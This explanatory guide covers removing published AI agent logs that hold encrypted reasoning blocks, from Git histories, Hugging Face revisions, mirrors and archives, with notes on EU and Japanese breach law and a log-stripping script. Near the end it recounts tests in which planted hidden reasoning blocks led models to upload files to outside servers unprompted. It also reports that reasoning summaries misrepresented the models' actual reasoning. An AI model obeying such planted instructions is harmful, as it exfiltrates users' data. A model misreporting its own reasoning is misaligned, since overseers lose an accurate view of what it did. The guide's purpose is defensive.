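A publisher can delete a log and stop most new downloads, but can't recall copies that other people have already made. This hardly matters for a credential that the owner has already replaced, but it matters much more for personal data, because nobody can issue a new name or date of birth. In some cases, the law also requires the publisher to tell a regulator or the people concerned.

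### Why deleting the file leaves it in the history

GitHub and Hugging Face keep repositories in Git, a version control system. Each time somebody commits changes, Git stores a snapshot of the whole project. Committing a deletion creates a new snapshot without the file, but the older snapshots still contain it. In the example below, the first two commands delete a log, and the third prints it in full from the previous commit.

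```
git rm logs/session.jsonl
git commit -m "Remove session log"
git show HEAD~1:logs/session.jsonl
```

To remove the log, the publisher has to rewrite the repository's history. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains how to do this with git-filter-repo, which can delete a file from every commit. If the log was ever moved or renamed, the publisher has to list its old paths too. The tool can also replace particular strings throughout the history, but it can't find a password inside an encrypted block.

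Git calculates each commit's identifier partly from the commit before it, so rewriting the history to remove a log from a June commit changes the identifier of every later commit. Links and automated jobs that rely on the old identifiers stop working, and the rewritten commits lose their digital signatures. A colleague who still has the old history can bring the log back with an ordinary pull and push.

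GitHub also warns that rewriting a repository's history can lead people to the removed data. Anyone with an older copy can compare the two histories to find what is missing. If the publisher removed a whole log, the comparison shows which log, but not which of its blocks contains a secret.

### Copies that remain on GitHub

Some copies survive even a complete rewrite:

| Copy | Why it survives | Who can remove it |
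|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (proposed changes) | Publishers can't overwrite GitHub's record of them | GitHub Support |
| Cached pages | They still open for anyone with the old commit's identifier | GitHub Support |
| Forks (copies in other GitHub accounts) | They belong to other users | The owner of each fork |
| Clones (copies on people's own machines) | GitHub has no access to them | Whoever has the clone |

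GitHub can't give publishers the contact details of fork owners. Its support staff clear pull requests and cached pages only after the publisher has cleaned everything else and no fork still refers to the data. They also help only when replacing credentials would not remove the risk, so they will probably refuse to help with a log that exposed only an API key.

A publisher whose log exposed customers' addresses has a stronger case, but can't show GitHub what an encrypted block contains. The best available evidence is the original log, if it records the agent opening the customer list. The documentation doesn't cover this situation.

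Under a separate policy, GitHub removes private information as "an exceptional service only for high-risk content". The information must pose a specific security risk, such as identity theft. A request may be worth trying when the owner of a fork does not respond.

Deleting the whole repository doesn't remove its forks either. When a user deletes a public repository, one of its public forks becomes the new main copy, The Stack reported. In 2024, Leon showed in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* that people could still reach data from deleted repositories and forks, and wrote that GitHub had designed it that way. Truffle Security, where Leon works, later added a function to its scanner that finds such commits, so a publisher can't count on an old commit's identifier staying unknown.

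Removing files from a repository's history does not delete them from Git LFS, an add-on that stores large files separately. GitHub's *Removing files from Git Large File Storage* says to delete the repository and recreate it, though GitHub Support can also clear leftover files as part of a removal request.

### Removing a dataset revision on Hugging Face

Hugging Face datasets also keep their old revisions. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* describes an operation called super-squash, which compresses the whole history into one commit. Super-squash keeps the current files, so the publisher has to delete or replace the log first. It is irreversible and available only through the site's API or Python library.

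Here too, an old log can remain in the history of a pull request, even if that pull request never changed the log. Unlike on GitHub, the publisher can fix this without help by opening each closed or merged pull request and choosing "Delete ref".

A second copy of the data may also exist in another format. According to Hugging Face's *Data Studio*, the site automatically converts the first 5 GB of every dataset to Parquet, a format for large tables. It puts the converted files on a separate branch called `refs/convert/parquet`, according to its dataset viewer documentation. The conversion presumably keeps the text, including any reasoning blocks.

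Super-squash may not clear the Parquet branch. In the forum thread *Unable to free up storage*, a user reports that squashing the main history freed no space, and suspects that the Parquet branch still refers to the old files. This is one person's guess about a storage quota, but it is a good reason to check the branch after removing files. Deleting the dataset and uploading a stripped version under a new name is simpler if the publisher can accept broken links.

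Hugging Face also offers storage buckets, which are not Git repositories and so have no commit history to rewrite. It recommends them to people who want to keep uploading new sessions from the agent's own folder. But if a publisher cleans the bucket and leaves the original logs in that folder, the next automatic sync could upload them again.

### Mirrors, archives and training data

People copy public datasets for ordinary reasons, and the copies can outlast the original by years. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes how somebody at a Brazilian lending company pasted code containing an Amazon cloud key into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of a million chats, which other users mirrored about 18 times. The chats date from April to August 2023, and the key still worked roughly three years later.

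Ayrey's team scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. They included 349 GitHub tokens, most of which could change code, and 8,594 database logins.

An earlier Truffle Security scan, reported in February 2025, found 11,908 working secrets in the December 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that AI companies use for training. The secrets often appeared in many places, and one API key appeared 57,029 times.

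The newer total is nearly 19 times as large, but the newer scan also covered nearly 19 times as much data. Both scans found about 30 working credentials per terabyte, so the larger total doesn't show that leaks have become more common. The Common Crawl result is also weaker evidence of persistence than the chatbot key, because the team tested those secrets within about two months of the crawl, when many may still have been on the original pages.

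Both scans covered only readable text, so neither shows how many secrets are in encrypted reasoning.

Truffle Security considered it impractical to contact about 12,000 website owners about the secrets in the archive, so it worked with the companies that had issued the most affected keys. They revoked or replaced several thousand, and those keys stopped working even though they were still in the archive. Truffle Security didn't try to have the secrets removed.

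Search engines keep copies too. In February 2025, the security company Lasso reported that Microsoft Copilot could return content from GitHub repositories that their owners had since deleted or made private. Copilot was drawing on data that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had cached from more than 20,000 repositories. Microsoft reportedly rated the problem low severity and fixed only part of it, according to AI Incident Database's *GitHub repositories*.

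A copy of a log can expose hidden reasoning only if it preserves an encrypted block exactly, so a search preview or a chatbot's paraphrase is unlikely to help a thief. A language model trained on the log probably couldn't reproduce a block of nearly two thousand random-looking characters either, but anyone who downloads the training data gets the original block.

Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, is a more serious case than the Internet Archive because it saves repositories with their history, while the Internet Archive saves individual web pages. Both accept removal requests, and a publisher can search each for the repository's address. A publisher can't search for private downloads. GitHub shows repository owners how many people cloned a repository, but only for the past 14 days, so an owner who checks in December can't see how many people cloned it in June.

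### What the platforms did about affected logs

Before publication, Panfilov and colleagues gave technical details of the attack and preliminary results from the scan to Hugging Face and to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They write that this allowed the platforms to reduce the immediate risk to affected users, but they don't report what either company did.

Neither company appears to have said publicly whether it removed affected logs, hid them or warned their owners. They may have acted privately, but publishers should assume that their logs are still online until they have checked.

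The platforms could have found logs that might be affected without decoding anything, by searching for the recognisable names of the encrypted fields. The search would also have flagged many harmless logs, but an unnecessary warning to their owners would have done little harm. Hugging Face has cooperated on the related problem of readable secrets. Ayrey writes that its chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, extended Truffle Security's tool to scan storage buckets.

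### Why personal data is harder to deal with

People can't replace a home address or purchase history the way they can replace a password. A government can issue a passport with a new number, but the developer who published the old number can't request a new passport for someone else.

The remaining options are to remove as many copies as possible and to warn the people affected. A warning can help because someone who knows their details are public is better prepared for a convincing fraudulent call.

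Publishers may also have to pass on deletion requests. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right, in many cases, to have an organisation erase their data. If the organisation has made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to tell others processing copies about the request. For a published log, that could mean writing to the owners of forks and mirrors.

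### When EU law requires a notification

The GDPR puts the main duty on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Article 33 requires the controller to notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours where feasible, but the controller can supply details later. The controller has to keep a record of the breach even when no notification is necessary.

Article 34 also requires telling the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. A leaked list of haircuts and prices probably wouldn't meet that test, but passport scans or medical notes might.

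A freelance developer working on a salon's accounts is usually a processor, someone who handles data on the salon's behalf. The developer must tell the salon about a data breach without undue delay, and the salon decides whether to notify anyone else. Hobbyists aren't automatically exempt. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activities, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Lindqvist* (2003), under the previous law, that putting other people's details on the open web doesn't fall within that exception.

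If the personal data was in the readable part of the log, these rules apply in the usual way. It is unsettled how they apply to data that was only in an encrypted block:

- **Was there a breach?** The GDPR's definition covers unauthorised disclosure of personal data and unauthorised access to it. Publishing a block made the data available to anyone who could get it decoded, but there may be no sign that anybody did.
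- **Does the encryption count as protection?** Article 34 makes an exception when the controller has made the data unintelligible to unauthorised people, for example by encrypting it. Here the AI provider encrypted the data, for its own reasons, and its server would process the block for a stranger.
- **When did the publisher become aware?** Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's regulators, set the point at reasonable certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. The board allows a short investigation first, but a publisher can't investigate the contents of a block.

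The same guidelines offer some help with the second question. A breach involving properly encrypted data may not need a notification at first, but the controller has to reassess the risk if someone later finds a weakness in the encryption. The August study showed that outsiders could read the text without breaking the cipher, and that access matters more to the people in the log than whether the cipher is intact. A publisher whose agent read sensitive customer data should therefore reassess the risk rather than rely on the encryption alone.

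### When Japanese law requires a notification

Article 26 of Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information requires businesses to report certain leaks to the Personal Information Protection Commission and to notify the people concerned. The commission's rules cover leaks of especially sensitive data such as medical history, leaks of data whose misuse could cause financial loss, leaks that someone may have caused for a wrongful purpose, and leaks involving more than 1,000 people. A business must file a first report promptly, which the commission interprets as within about three to five days. A full report is due within 30 days, or 60 if a wrongful purpose is suspected.

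A log with the names and purchases of a few customers might fall outside these categories. But if a thief deliberately decoded it, the wrongful-purpose rule could apply regardless of how many people were affected. The rules also cover leaks that have probably happened but haven't been confirmed, so it matters whether an unread block counts as one.

Under the commission's guidance, a business that recovers all the data before any outsider sees it has not had a leak, but that is almost impossible to prove for a public log. The rules also exempt data under advanced encryption. According to the commission, that exemption requires both a strong cipher and proper control over the means of decrypting the data. An encrypted block probably does not qualify if any customer of the provider could get it decoded.

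Lawmakers have been revising both laws. In November 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed requiring notification to regulators only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. A publisher who may have to give notice should check the current text and get legal advice quickly, because the deadline could pass before they are certain about the block.

### When removal is still worth the effort

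If a log exposed only credentials and the owner has replaced them all, removing the log adds little protection. GitHub says that revoking a secret may be enough and that rewriting the repository's history may not be justified. The developer in the invented session could reasonably leave the old commits alone.

Removal becomes worthwhile, even after months in public, if that agent also printed a page of customer orders while testing the database. Taking the log down stops new copies, and a future flaw could make the old encrypted blocks readable again. The same is true of confidential source code and of keys that would take months to replace. Removal is most effective when a log has no forks and few downloads, because the publisher may still control nearly every copy.

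For most research logs, publishing a version without the encrypted reasoning is better than deleting the log. Other people can still check the commands, results and answers, although they can no longer resume a run with its original reasoning. If the log is deleted, readers may turn to a mirror that still has the encrypted blocks. Owners of forks and mirrors can replace their copies with the stripped version, and they are more likely to cooperate if they don't lose the dataset.

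The publisher should strip every reasoning block, including those that seem harmless. If only three of 47 blocks are missing, anyone with an old copy knows which three to try first. The publisher also has to replace the repository's old history, since a new commit alone would leave the original log in it.

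## How can agent logs be shared safely now?

Before publishing an agent log, a developer should delete every reasoning block, run a secret scanner over the remaining text, and then read that text. A short script can delete the blocks almost perfectly. Scanning and reading are slower and less reliable, so it also helps to keep valuable secrets away from the agent.

### Where each provider puts the blocks

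| Provider | What to look for | What to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `thinking` blocks (encrypted text in `signature`) and `redacted_thinking` blocks (encrypted text in `data`) | The whole block |
| OpenAI | `reasoning` items with an `encrypted_content` field | The field, or the whole item |
| Google | `thoughtSignature` or `thought_signature`, next to visible text or a function call | Only the field |

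Anthropic warns developers that code selecting only `thinking` blocks will skip the redacted ones. The warning is about sending blocks back to the server, but a script that makes the same mistake when removing reasoning from logs would leave encrypted reasoning in the published file.

Google's format creates the opposite risk, that a script will delete too much. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, the encrypted field is in the same message part as its function call, so removing the whole part also removes the agent's command. When the model makes several calls at once, only the first has the field. In logs from Google's OpenAI-compatible interface, the field is two levels further down, under `extra_content`.

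Agent software can also rename or move these fields when it saves a session. A script should therefore search every level of the file.

### Stripping a log

The Python script below handles all three formats. It expects a `.jsonl` file, which has one JSON entry per line.

```python
import json, sys

BLOCKS = ("thinking", "redacted_thinking")
FIELDS = ("encrypted_content", "thoughtSignature",
          "thought_signature", "thinkingSignature")

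def hidden(x):
    return isinstance(x, dict) and x.get("type") in BLOCKS

def strip(x):
    if isinstance(x, list):
        return [strip(i) for i in x if not hidden(i)]
    if isinstance(x, dict):
        return {k: strip(v) for k, v in x.items()
                if k not in FIELDS and not hidden(v)}
    return x

for line in sys.stdin:
    if line.strip():
        print(json.dumps(strip(json.loads(line)), ensure_ascii=False))
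```

The developer runs it with `python strip_log.py < raw.jsonl > clean.jsonl`, which leaves the original file unchanged.

Here is an invented excerpt from an OpenAI log, split over several lines for readability. The reasoning item has the same layout as one a user posted in the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*.

```json
[
  { "type": "reasoning",
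    "id": "rs_0f3a",
    "encrypted_content": "gAAAAABqT7x1...",
    "summary": [ { "type": "summary_text",
                   "text": "Checking why the export failed" } ] },
  { "type": "function_call",
    "name": "run_command",
    "arguments": "{\"command\": \"tail export.log\"}" },
  { "type": "function_call_output",
    "output": "login failed: report_bot / Tulip-Ferry-88" }
]
```

After stripping, it looks like this:

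```json
[
  { "type": "reasoning",
    "id": "rs_0f3a",
    "summary": [ { "type": "summary_text",
                   "text": "Checking why the export failed" } ] },
  { "type": "function_call",
    "name": "run_command",
    "arguments": "{\"command\": \"tail export.log\"}" },
  { "type": "function_call_output",
    "output": "login failed: report_bot / Tulip-Ferry-88" }
]
```

The script removed the encrypted text and kept the summary, the command and its output. It also left the password in the last line, because it doesn't change the visible history.

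For Claude logs, the script deletes the readable summary along with the block. Newer Claude models leave the summary field empty by default, so usually no summary is lost. Some of these models also write short progress updates between tool calls, which Anthropic also returns as `thinking` blocks. A publisher who wants to keep the updates can delete only the `signature` field from those blocks.

### Checking that nothing is left

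Two searches of the stripped file catch most mistakes:

```
grep -cE '[A-Za-z0-9+/_=-]{200,}' clean.jsonl
grep -cE 'encrypted_content|redacted_thinking|[Ss]ignature' clean.jsonl
```

The first search counts lines that contain an unbroken run of 200 or more characters of the kind used in encrypted blocks. The shortest block that jqit_suwa measured had 340 characters, so this search would have found every block measured. The second search looks for the field names. It also matches ordinary conversation, such as a discussion of a function's signature, so somebody should check the matches if the count is above zero.

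The first search can also find reasoning blocks that the script missed. If the agent opened an old log during the session, that log's reasoning blocks are inside a tool result, which the script treats as plain text and leaves unchanged. This is most likely when the developer asked the agent to clean up earlier logs.

The first search will also turn up screenshots, because logs store images as long strings. The publisher has to open each one and look at it, since a text scanner can't detect a password in a picture.

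### Which logs to strip

In their paper, Panfilov and colleagues recommend stripping encrypted reasoning from logs if the agent was exposed to secret or private information. In the Snyk summary, they describe stripping as the only remedy, without that condition.

Anthropic's rule is narrower than either. When developers remove secrets or personal data from a conversation they want to continue, Anthropic tells them to also remove every thinking block after the first place the data appears. Earlier blocks can stay because a model can't repeat a password before it has received it. But a publisher applying the rule has to find that first place, which may be in notes from an earlier session that the log doesn't include.

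The advice in the Snyk summary is the easiest to follow, because a script can strip the encrypted reasoning blocks from a thousand logs in minutes. The paper's condition requires the publisher to judge what the agent saw, and nobody can check that judgement by reading the blocks. This may be manageable for one short session, but a research group releasing a thousand logs would have to examine each one.

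The one advantage of the paper's version is that harmless logs can keep their reasoning. A benchmark run with invented data and no real keys might qualify if other people need to continue it. Stripping the reasoning should be the default for all other logs.

### Scanning and reading the visible history

Most of the credentials in the August scan were also in the readable text, so stripping the encrypted blocks would have left those copies in the logs. The credential scanner should run after the blocks are stripped, because some scanners flag any random-looking string and would otherwise report thousands of them.

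LangWatch's *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* describes how one commercial tool finds credentials. The tool first looks for known formats, such as GitHub tokens and the passwords in database addresses, and then for similarly shaped strings from services it has no rule for. Finally, it uses context to catch the value in a sentence like "the admin password is ...". It replaces each credential with the marker `[SECRET]`, which shows readers where something was removed.

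The last two methods apply only when a value looks random enough to be a real credential, so a password made of ordinary words, like `Tulip-Ferry-88`, might get through. LangWatch considers redacting too much to be as serious a bug as a leak, because a log full of blanks is useless for finding faults. Developers can add their own patterns for credentials in a format that only their company uses.

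A person still has to read the result, because a credential scanner won't flag a list of customers and their haircuts or a remark about a colleague's illness. For a long log, it makes sense to read the tool results first, especially the contents of files and databases, because they can contain data the developer has forgotten about. The reviewer should check the exact file that will be uploaded. LangWatch's tool for sending problem reports has a `--dry-run` option that prints what would be sent.

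### Redacting early or late

Software can remove secrets at three points, and only the earliest also keeps them out of the reasoning.

| When | Effect on readable text | Effect on reasoning blocks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model receives the text | Protects every copy | Keeps the secret out | The agent can't use the value directly |
| When the log is written | Protects every copy made from that log | None | A wrongly removed value is gone for good |
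| Before publication | Protects the published copy | None, unless the publisher strips them | The raw log still exists, and people forget the step |

All three work only for secrets that the software recognises.

LangWatch redacts logs when it receives them, before storing them. Unlike cleaning up before publication, this also covers logs that nobody planned to publish, such as the ones stolen from Cursor. But the agent's software may already have saved an unredacted copy on the developer's disk, which LangWatch doesn't change.

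Early redaction also destroys evidence. If the log later leaks, a `[SECRET]` marker shows that the agent read a credential at that point, but the developer may not be able to tell which one. A team that handles customer data should probably redact early anyway. A single developer who publishes a log twice a year only needs to clean a copy before publishing it, provided the original stays private.

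### Giving the agent less to reveal

An agent can't leak a credential it never received, and a leaked credential does little harm if it gives access to nothing valuable. In the invented session from earlier, the agent read a cloud key, a GitHub token and the password to a live database. The developer could instead have provided a cloud credential that expired after an hour, a token that could only read one public repository, and a login to a test database of invented customers. All three could still have ended up in the reasoning, but a stranger who decoded them a week later would have gained almost nothing.

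Restricting where a credential works also helps, because a thief with a valid key looks like a legitimate user. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, David (2026) describes a data breach at Uber, another customer of the supplier that exposed Cursor's logs. Uber said an attacker used the supplier's valid credentials to read driver's licence data, and its alerts never went off. David advises companies to limit what each supplier's key can do and which networks it works from, send suppliers as little data as possible, and practise cutting a supplier off quickly. After its own break-in, Cursor expanded its network restrictions so that stolen credentials would not work outside their intended location.

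These measures have limits. Some faults appear only with real data, so a developer may have to give an agent access to the live database. The log of that session is a poor candidate for publication, even after thorough cleaning.

Raw logs should also stay out of shared repositories and workspaces, as Panfilov and colleagues advise. If the agent saves its sessions in a subfolder of the project, adding that subfolder to `.gitignore`, the list of files Git should leave out, prevents most accidental commits. `.gitignore` has no effect on logs that Git already tracks.

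### What a stripped log can no longer do

Stripping makes a log harder to resume, though how much harder depends on the provider and on where the session stopped.

- **Anthropic** requires the blocks only while the model is in the middle of using a tool. Developers may leave out the reasoning from finished turns, but not a block between two that they keep, which is another reason to strip all of them.
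- **OpenAI** strongly recommends returning reasoning items when the model has called a function, because the model then gives better results with fewer tokens, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*.
- **Google** rejects a request to a Gemini 3 model if a function call in the current turn lacks its encrypted field. It doesn't check earlier turns, and it documents a placeholder value for histories that never had the field.

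If a log ends with a finished answer, the model should usually be able to resume from the visible history alone. A log that stops halfway through a series of commands may cause an error. In either case, the model may have to work some things out again, which uses more tokens.

Publishers can remove the encrypted reasoning blocks from the newest Claude models' logs without any loss to other people, because the account check already prevents others from using those blocks.

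Keeping the encrypted reasoning blocks in a redacted log can cause errors when someone resumes the session from it. Where Anthropic checks that the earlier conversation is unchanged, replacing a password in the visible text invalidates every block after it, and the server may then reject the whole request. Removing the blocks from the redacted log avoids that error. The publisher can keep the unedited original private and resume from it.

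Researchers lose more from stripped logs, because they can't use them to check summaries against the actual reasoning. When Panfilov and colleagues decoded reasoning, they found many summaries that misrepresented it. In one mathematics problem, the summary described careful work towards a solution, while the actual reasoning began by stating the answer from memory. But researchers have no approved way to read the encrypted blocks today, so they mainly lose the chance that a provider will one day unlock them. A publisher can keep the token counts, which still show where the model reasoned at length.

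### Resuming somebody else's log

People who download a log with its reasoning blocks intact also take a risk, because a block can contain instructions they can't see. The model treats the block as its own earlier reasoning, so it tends to rely on the contents.

Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this twice. In the first test, they planted a block in a conversation and asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a script that would add a slide to a presentation. The script added the slide but also uploaded the presentation to an outside server. In the second test, Claude Opus 4.7 continued a long research run containing a planted block and uploaded a file of notes after every change it made. Nothing in the visible conversation asked for either upload.

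The providers' fixes make this harder, and no one has reported it happening outside a test. Running the stripping script on a downloaded log before resuming it is still an easy way to avoid the problem. The visible text can also contain malicious instructions, so the resumed agent should have no access to anything valuable.

### Who should bear the burden?

Publishers have good reason to complain that they can't read part of their own files. They can't check it, correct it or find out what customer information it contains. Anthropic acknowledges that the encrypted blocks can hold private information that people can't see when they inspect a transcript. Panfilov and colleagues write that hiding users' data from them while leaving it open to outsiders "provides neither privacy nor security". That was a fair description in July, but it is less true of new blocks that work only in one account,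 though their owners still can't read them.

Providers hide reasoning for safety as well as commercial reasons. Anthropic argues that a system trained on Claude's reasoning can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Hiding reasoning also keeps some harmful material from users. In one test, Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about which cars are easy to steal, but to answer only with advice for manufacturers. The answer was harmless, but the reasoning described the weaknesses a thief would use. The researchers count this as one reason to hide reasoning. They note that a provider could instead train models to avoid such thoughts, but that this might make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

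A provider could offer a check that reports whether an encrypted block contains a credential or personal data without showing the text. Letting customers decrypt their own blocks wouldn't work, because some customers would use the reasoning to train other models. The check would go slightly further than the researchers' minimum demand that providers disclose when hidden reasoning contains personal information.

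Two other proposals would keep the reasoning out of logs, either by storing it on the provider's servers or by deleting it after each turn. OpenAI already offers roughly the first to customers who let it store their responses. They can continue a session by referring to the previous response, and they receive encrypted reasoning only if they ask for it. A developer building an agent on OpenAI's service can therefore use this option now, unless the customer needs zero data retention.

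Some versions of Qwen already offer the option of deleting the reasoning. This does little harm when the model answers a single question, but an agent on its fortieth command would have to reconstruct its plan from the visible history each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and some older Claude models already ignore reasoning from finished turns, but the developer still receives the reasoning blocks, so this doesn't help anyone who publishes a log.

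Providers should bear most of the burden. They chose the design largely for their own benefit, and they can protect every customer with one change on their servers. If developers have to strip the encrypted blocks themselves, only those who have heard of the problem will be protected. In the meantime, agent software and hosting sites could help by stripping the blocks whenever someone exports or uploads a log, with an option to turn this off for the few people who need a resumable log.
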